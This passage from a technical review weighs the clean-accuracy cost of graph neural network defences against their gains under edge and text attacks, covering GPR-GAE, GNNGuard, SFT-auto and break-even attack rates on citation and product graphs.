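With so few runs, a difference has to be roughly three or four standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The Soft Median's gain is well above that threshold, but none of the three losses in clean accuracy reaches it. The GPRGNN's gain is borderline by itself, but Gosch and colleagues found similar or larger gains on Cora-ML and Pubmed, so there is little reason to doubt it.

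All four networks lost clean accuracy when trained against PR-BCD, by 1.4 points on average. This consistency is some evidence of a real loss, since four losses would occur one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely and independent. The networks share a dataset, however, so their results are not fully independent. With training against LR-BCD, the GCN and the GPRGNN lost accuracy, APPNP was practically unchanged and the GAT gained 1.3 points. The data therefore support a small loss from training against PR-BCD, probably one or two points, but are not enough to rank the networks by the size of that loss.

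The calculation may be too pessimistic because two networks may have used the same splits. An unusually hard split would then lower both scores, so the difference between them would vary less than the separate scores do. Papers could show this by publishing the difference for each split.

The comparison is also limited by its small test set, which contains 10% of Cora's nodes, or about 270, so a loss of 1.6 points is only four or five nodes per split. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 10% of the nodes, the standard error of the difference on $n$ test nodes is about $\sqrt{0.10/n}$, which is 1.9 points for 270 nodes. The test would need about 1,600 nodes for a loss of 1.6 points to reach two standard errors, even without any variation from retraining.

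### When a defence pays for itself

If we know how often attacks happen, we can combine the loss on clean graphs with the gain on attacked ones. The calculation below uses Lee and Park's figures but does not appear in their paper.

Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the graph is under attack, $C$ the clean cost and $R$ the gain under attack. The defence loses $C$ in a share $1-p$ of cases and gains $R$ in the rest, so it raises average accuracy when $pR>(1-p)C$, or

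$$p>\frac{C}{C+R}.$$

For the GPRGNN at $\varepsilon=0.25$, the break-even attack rate is $1.6/(1.6+9.3)$, or about 15%. If attacks are rarer than that, the self-trained network without adversarial training makes fewer mistakes overall.

| Defence and control | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained GPRGNN, self-trained GPRGNN | 39% | 15% | 12% |
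| Adversarially trained GAT, self-trained GAT | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Adversarially trained GCN, self-trained GCN | never | never | never |
| Soft Median, ordinary GCN | 22% | 13% | 10% |

A "case" here is a whole graph, not a node, because the attacker spreads one budget over the entire test set. The formula assumes that every attack has the stated budget and is computed against the network in use. Weaker attacks do less damage to the undefended network, so the defence gains less and the threshold is higher, as the column for $\varepsilon=0.1$ shows. The formula also assumes that the defence does not change how often people attack, although a successful defence might discourage them.

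The least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally bad. In fraud detection, a mistake during an attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one. If it does ten times as much, the gain is multiplied by ten and the GPRGNN's threshold falls to $1.6/(1.6+93)$, or 1.7%.

The threshold is uncertain because the loss in clean accuracy is uncertain. If the true loss is zero, the defence is worth using at any attack rate. If it is 4.7 points, two standard errors above the estimate, the threshold is 34%.

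The threshold also depends on the control. The adversarially trained GAT has a very low threshold because its control is so fragile. Someone free to choose any network would compare it with the self-trained APPNP, which has 82.3% clean accuracy and 54.7% under attack. The GAT is worse on both, so it is never the better choice. The adversarially trained GPRGNN still can be, but against APPNP it loses more clean accuracy (2.8 points) and gains less under attack (6.4 points), which doubles its threshold to 30%.

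### Repairing the graph before classification

Lee and Park's purifier, GPR-GAE, repairs the graph before an ordinary classifier uses it. It is a graph auto-encoder, a network that compresses a graph into vectors and reconstructs the edges from them.

An ordinary auto-encoder of this type has a weakness under attack. It averages each node with its neighbours, which makes falsely linked nodes look alike, and then predicts edges between nodes that look alike. It would therefore tend to approve the false edge. GPR-GAE instead describes each node with eight filters,

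$$H_k=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\gamma_{k,m}\tilde A^m XW,\qquad k=0,\dots,7,$$

where $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-links and each filter learns its own coefficients. A coefficient can be negative, so one filter may subtract the immediate neighbours while another adds them, and the combined description keeps differences that an average would erase.

Training needs neither labels nor an attack algorithm.

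1. Add random false edges to the training graph, three for every two real ones.
2. Delete a random 20% of the real edges and 20% of the false ones, and give the remaining edges random weights.
3. Compute the filters on this damaged graph, and score each pair of nodes from the two nodes' descriptions.
4. Adjust the network so that real edges score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.

At test time, GPR-GAE replaces each edge's weight with its score, runs again on the reweighted graph, and repeats this up to five times. The classifier then uses the final weights. A false edge that scores 0.3 in the first round has less influence on the descriptions in the second, so it may be easier to recognise.

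The next table shows how adding the purifier affects the four self-trained classifiers on Cora. Each cell gives the figure without the purifier on the left and with it on the right. The attacks are PR-BCD, with gradients computed through both the purifier and the classifier.

| Classifier | Clean | $\varepsilon=0.25$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.5 → 81.6 | 52.7 → 69.0 | 37.2 → 60.8 |
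| GAT | 79.4 → 79.4 | 36.5 → 69.3 | 24.8 → 60.5 |
| GPRGNN | 81.1 → 80.7 | 51.8 → 70.2 | 36.8 → 61.6 |
| APPNP | 82.3 → 82.5 | 54.7 → 71.4 | 37.7 → 65.2 |

The largest loss in clean accuracy is 0.9 points, and the average loss over these and the four ordinarily trained versions is 0.2 points. Even for the GCN, the break-even share at $\varepsilon=0.25$ is only 5%. Under attack, the four classifiers differ by up to 18 points without the purifier but by less than three with it, so almost all of their robustness comes from the purifier.

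Lee and Park support the repeated steps with a convergence theorem. If each step multiplies the distance between any two graphs by at most a fixed factor below 1, repeated steps lead to a single stable graph. They measured this factor on 100 pairs of graphs with random extra edges, and the largest value was 0.40 on Cora and below 0.46 on the other five datasets. At 0.40, five steps would shrink the distance between two graphs to 1% of its original value.

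The condition evidently fails for some of the edges an attacker chooses, even though it held for random ones. If it held for attacked graphs, the purifier would turn the attacked and clean graphs into practically the same graph, and the classifier would have nearly the same accuracy on both. But the accuracy of the ordinary GPRGNN with the purifier falls from 81.6% to 70.6% at $\varepsilon=0.25$.

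In a test on Citeseer, a version of the purifier that ran only once and then kept or removed each edge outright had higher clean accuracy than the repeated version but lost more accuracy under attack.

The reliability of the robust figures depends on the attack. Lee and Park tried eight loss functions and found that the one that works best against other defences was not the strongest against GPR-GAE, so they used a different one there. This test is more careful than those most inventors run on their own defences, but it still uses a standard attack with adjusted settings, not one designed around the purifier. Their cost analysis counts only edges that are present in the graph, which implies that GPR-GAE can weaken false edges but cannot restore deleted ones. An attacker could therefore try using more of the budget for deletions, which worked well against GNNGuard and the Soft Median.

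### The price of wrongly removed edges

Older purifiers remove edges outright and block gradients, so Lee and Park compared them under attacks transferred from an ordinary GCN. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PR-BCD with $\varepsilon=0.25$. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Defence | Citeseer | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 71.5 / 40.0 | 75.1 / 37.1 | 70.8 / 43.1 |
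| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8 / 50.4 | 74.3 / 46.4 | 67.6 / 43.9 |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7 / 59.8 | 70.7 / 68.0 | – |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 / 60.8 | 73.0 / 70.5 | – |
| Soft Median with diffusion | 71.7 / 52.1 | 73.9 / 53.5 | 70.5 / 44.4 |
| EvenNet | 72.9 / 57.0 | 75.0 / 64.5 | 66.2 / 46.7 |
| GPR-GAE | 71.2 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 73.5 | 69.1 / 49.2 |

GOOD-AT, which trains detectors to recognise adversarial edges, loses 3.4 points of clean accuracy on Citeseer and 2.1 on Pubmed. This may be partly because it uses 20 detectors and removes an edge if any one of them flags it. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, independently of the others, together they would remove $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%, of genuine edges. The detectors' errors surely overlap more than this assumes, which would lower the figure, but the rule still makes removal more likely. GPR-GAE only lowers an edge's weight, so a mistaken score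 does less harm.

Jaccard-GCN, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, is the least effective of the purifiers. On ogbn-arxiv, where Lee and Park replaced its word-overlap rule with a limit on cosine similarity, it lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.8. It would therefore improve average accuracy only if more than four graphs in five were attacked. The figures for Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN are also best cases, because Mujkanovic and colleagues did much more damage to both with attacks that took the defence into account.

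GPR-GAE's advantage is smaller on the large graph, ogbn-arxiv. It loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy, too much to attribute to the choice of test nodes when there are tens of thousands of them. It gains 6.1 points under attack, for a break-even share of 22%. Its 49.2% under attack is also below the 55.5% that Kong and colleagues obtained on this dataset with a plain network that ignores edges. An adaptive attack could lower it further, but Lee and Park could not run one because the gradients for all edges did not fit in memory. They suggest that this could count as an advantage of the method, but it would protect only against attackers who have neither a larger machine nor an approximation that needs less memory.

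### Robustness to edges at the expense of text

A defence against changed edges can reduce accuracy on clean graphs, and it can also make a network more vulnerable to changed features. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, measured the second effect on ten graphs whose nodes carry text, such as paper abstracts, product descriptions and user profiles.

Each network used text features from RoBERTa, a language model, and was tested under two attacks. The first changes 20% of the edges and is computed against an ordinary GCN with bag-of-words features. The second uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the texts of 40% of the test nodes so that each text fits neither its node's class nor the classes of the node's neighbours. The tests also included large language models that classify a node by reading its text. The strongest, Mistral-7B, was fine-tuned on prompts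 containing the node's text and the texts of up to six neighbours.

WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean graph, then under the edge attack, then under the text attack.

| Model | Cora | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.76 / 73.31 / 81.12 | 84.86 / 31.54 / 73.27 |
| GNNGuard | 83.64 / 83.64 / 51.91 | 83.03 / 83.03 / 47.12 |
| RUNG | 84.93 / 84.56 / 62.12 | 84.37 / 82.73 / 48.07 |
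| Soft Median with diffusion | 85.36 / 80.01 / 65.99 | 83.53 / 81.43 / 51.45 |
| Mistral-7B with neighbours | 88.25 / 82.35 / 75.65 | 87.75 / 86.00 / 51.53 |

On Cora, GNNGuard lowers clean accuracy by 4.1 points and removes all the damage from the edge attack. But the text attack lowers GNNGuard's accuracy by 31.7 points, compared with only 6.6 for the GCN. On WikiCS, the undefended GCN performs worst of the five models under the edge attack and best under the text attack.

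A short calculation suggests that this is because GNNGuard behaves almost like a network that ignores edges. If an attacker successfully rewrote 40% of the texts, a classifier that used only each node's own text would keep 60% of its clean accuracy. For GNNGuard on Cora, that would be $0.6\times83.64$, or 50.2%, close to the measured 51.91%. On WikiCS, it would be 49.8%, compared with a measured 47.12%. Ignoring edges also explains why the edge attack has no effect on GNNGuard. The GCN, by contrast, can still recover a node's class from its neighbours when the node's own text is false.

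Rewriting a whole text is a drastic change. If a paper's abstract now describes another subject, its original label may no longer apply, though the label clearly still applies to a fraudster who rewrites a profile.

GNNGuard's strong result under the edge attack depends on the features. With bag-of-words features on ogbn-arxiv, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised accuracy under attack from 32.9% to 39.3%. With RoBERTa features, clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points and accuracy under attack rose from 45.3% to 71.2%. Lei and colleagues attribute the larger gain to RoBERTa's better separation of edges within a class from edges between classes. But the attacker used bag-of-words features in both cases. When the attacker also used RoBERTa features, a GCN's accuracy on WikiCS fell from 31.5% to 20.9%. An attack restricted to edges above a chosen similarity harmed GNNGuard most when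 this limit was close to GNNGuard's own threshold.

Better text models also change how much accuracy is lost by ignoring edges. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B with and without the neighbours' texts. Leaving the neighbours out lowered clean accuracy from 95.08% to 94.98% on Pubmed, from 77.84% to 76.83% on ogbn-arxiv, from 88.25% to 82.96% on Cora, and from 89.74% to 77.19% on Computer, a network of computer products. Ignoring edges makes a model immune to edge attacks. On Computer, this still lowers accuracy by more than 12 points, but on Pubmed it lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point, compared with almost eight points for Kipf and Welling's network. Some of that difference must come from the larger training set, since Lei and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes.

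### A model that looks for both attacks

To reduce this trade-off, Lei and colleagues propose SFT-auto, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B that first predicts whether a node is under attack and then selects which evidence to use.

SFT-auto is trained on ordinary examples, examples labelled "text_attacked" in which a node's text comes from a different class, and examples without the node's own text, which the model must classify from the neighbours. At test time, it flags nodes whose text looks false and classifies them from their neighbours alone. It treats a node as the victim of an edge attack if the node's cosine similarity to more than half of its neighbours is below 0.5, and then classifies the node from its own text and the similar neighbours.

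The results vary widely between graphs. The table compares SFT-auto with the version of Mistral-7B that always uses neighbours. Photo is a network of photography products.

| Graph | Clean change | Change under edge attack | Change under text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | −4.98 | +0.24 | +1.10 |
| Citeseer | −1.61 | +2.71 | +21.52 |
| Pubmed | −0.34 | −2.44 | +5.59 |
| WikiCS | −1.35 | −1.95 | +26.30 |
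| Photo | −2.93 | +2.27 | +14.20 |

On WikiCS, SFT-auto would gain more accuracy under attack than it loses on clean data if text attacks affected more than about 5% of cases. On Cora, the threshold is 82%, so the defence is hardly worth using. SFT-auto helps mainly against text attacks and does not consistently improve on a model that already resists edge attacks well.

The text attack also resembles the training examples, since both replace a node's text with material from another class. A subtler attacker could keep most of the original text and change only enough to mislead the classifier, and the detector was not trained on such texts.

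### Larger graphs and heterophilic graphs

On their three largest graphs, Lei and colleagues tested several defences that earlier papers had tested mainly on small citation networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the transferred edge attack, both with RoBERTa features.

| Network | Photo (48,362 nodes) | Computer (87,229 nodes) | ogbn-arxiv (169,343 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
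| GCN | 86.46 / 57.37 | 89.24 / 55.09 | 73.29 / 45.28 |
| GCORN | 85.64 / 53.80 | 87.51 / 46.08 | 73.69 / 41.82 |
| GNNGuard | 83.07 / 63.04 | 82.38 / 63.07 | 71.16 / 71.16 |
| Guardual | 79.78 / 73.78 | 77.39 / 71.30 | 72.17 / 72.15 |
| GRAND | 85.54 / 69.54 | 88.13 / 64.94 | 75.85 / 69.80 |

GRAND, which trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features set to zero, has the best balance of clean accuracy and robustness. It loses about a point of clean accuracy on the two product networks and gains 2.6 points on ogbn-arxiv, while its accuracy under attack is 10 to 25 points higher than the GCN's. GCORN, which limits how much a layer can magnify a change in the features, makes the GCN less robust to changed edges on all three graphs.

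Guardual, Lei and colleagues' own variant of GNNGuard, keeps more edges during training and applies a stricter similarity threshold at test time. On Computer, it lowers clean accuracy by 11.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 16.2, giving a break-even share of 42%, compared with 10% for GRAND. Guardual would rank first on all three graphs by accuracy under attack alone.

These are transfer attacks, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GRAND kept only a small advantage under adaptive attacks. The ogbn-arxiv figures come from a single split, so they don't show how much results vary between splits.

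In one of Lei and colleagues' poisoning tests, an attack raised EvenNet's accuracy from 67.05% to 81.09%. The attack removed edges within classes and added edges between them on Instagram, a graph of user profiles with two classes. The accuracy of the GCN, which relies on immediate neighbours, fell from 66.68% to 63.86%. EvenNet probably improved because the altered edges reveal the labels. When most edges in a two-class graph join opposite classes, a node two links away usually belongs to the same class, and EvenNet uses those nodes. Accuracy after such an attack therefore partly measures whether a network can learn the attacker's pattern.

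There is still little evidence for heterophilic graphs. Lee and Park included Chameleon, reduced to 890 nodes by removing duplicates, and GPR-GAE outperformed adversarial training on it under adaptive PR-BCD attacks. *RGDM* (2026) adds a robust diffusion model to LHS, a defence designed for heterophilic graphs. On Chameleon, this raised clean accuracy from 72.31% to 74.02%, and raised accuracy from 70.03% to 72.41% when Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. On Actor, a graph of film actors, clean accuracy rose from 38.87% to 41.80%, and accuracy under the same attack rose from 35.37% to 37.90%. The baseline was a network already defended by LHS, so these results do not show how the two defences affect clean accuracy relative to an undefended network.

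*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) concerns attackers who falsify training labels instead of edges. Its method still gave some protection on Actor under strong attacks, but it suits homophilic graphs better because its training objective relies on linked nodes that share a label.

In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the variation on heterophilic graphs is often as large as the effect. On Squirrel, for example, a single change by their nearly random baseline flipped 10.93% of GRAND's targets, with a standard deviation of 10.74 points. Flip rates also don't measure the loss of clean accuracy, so Gosch and colleagues' experiment on Squirrel, which found a small loss and an uncertain gain, remains the more direct evidence.
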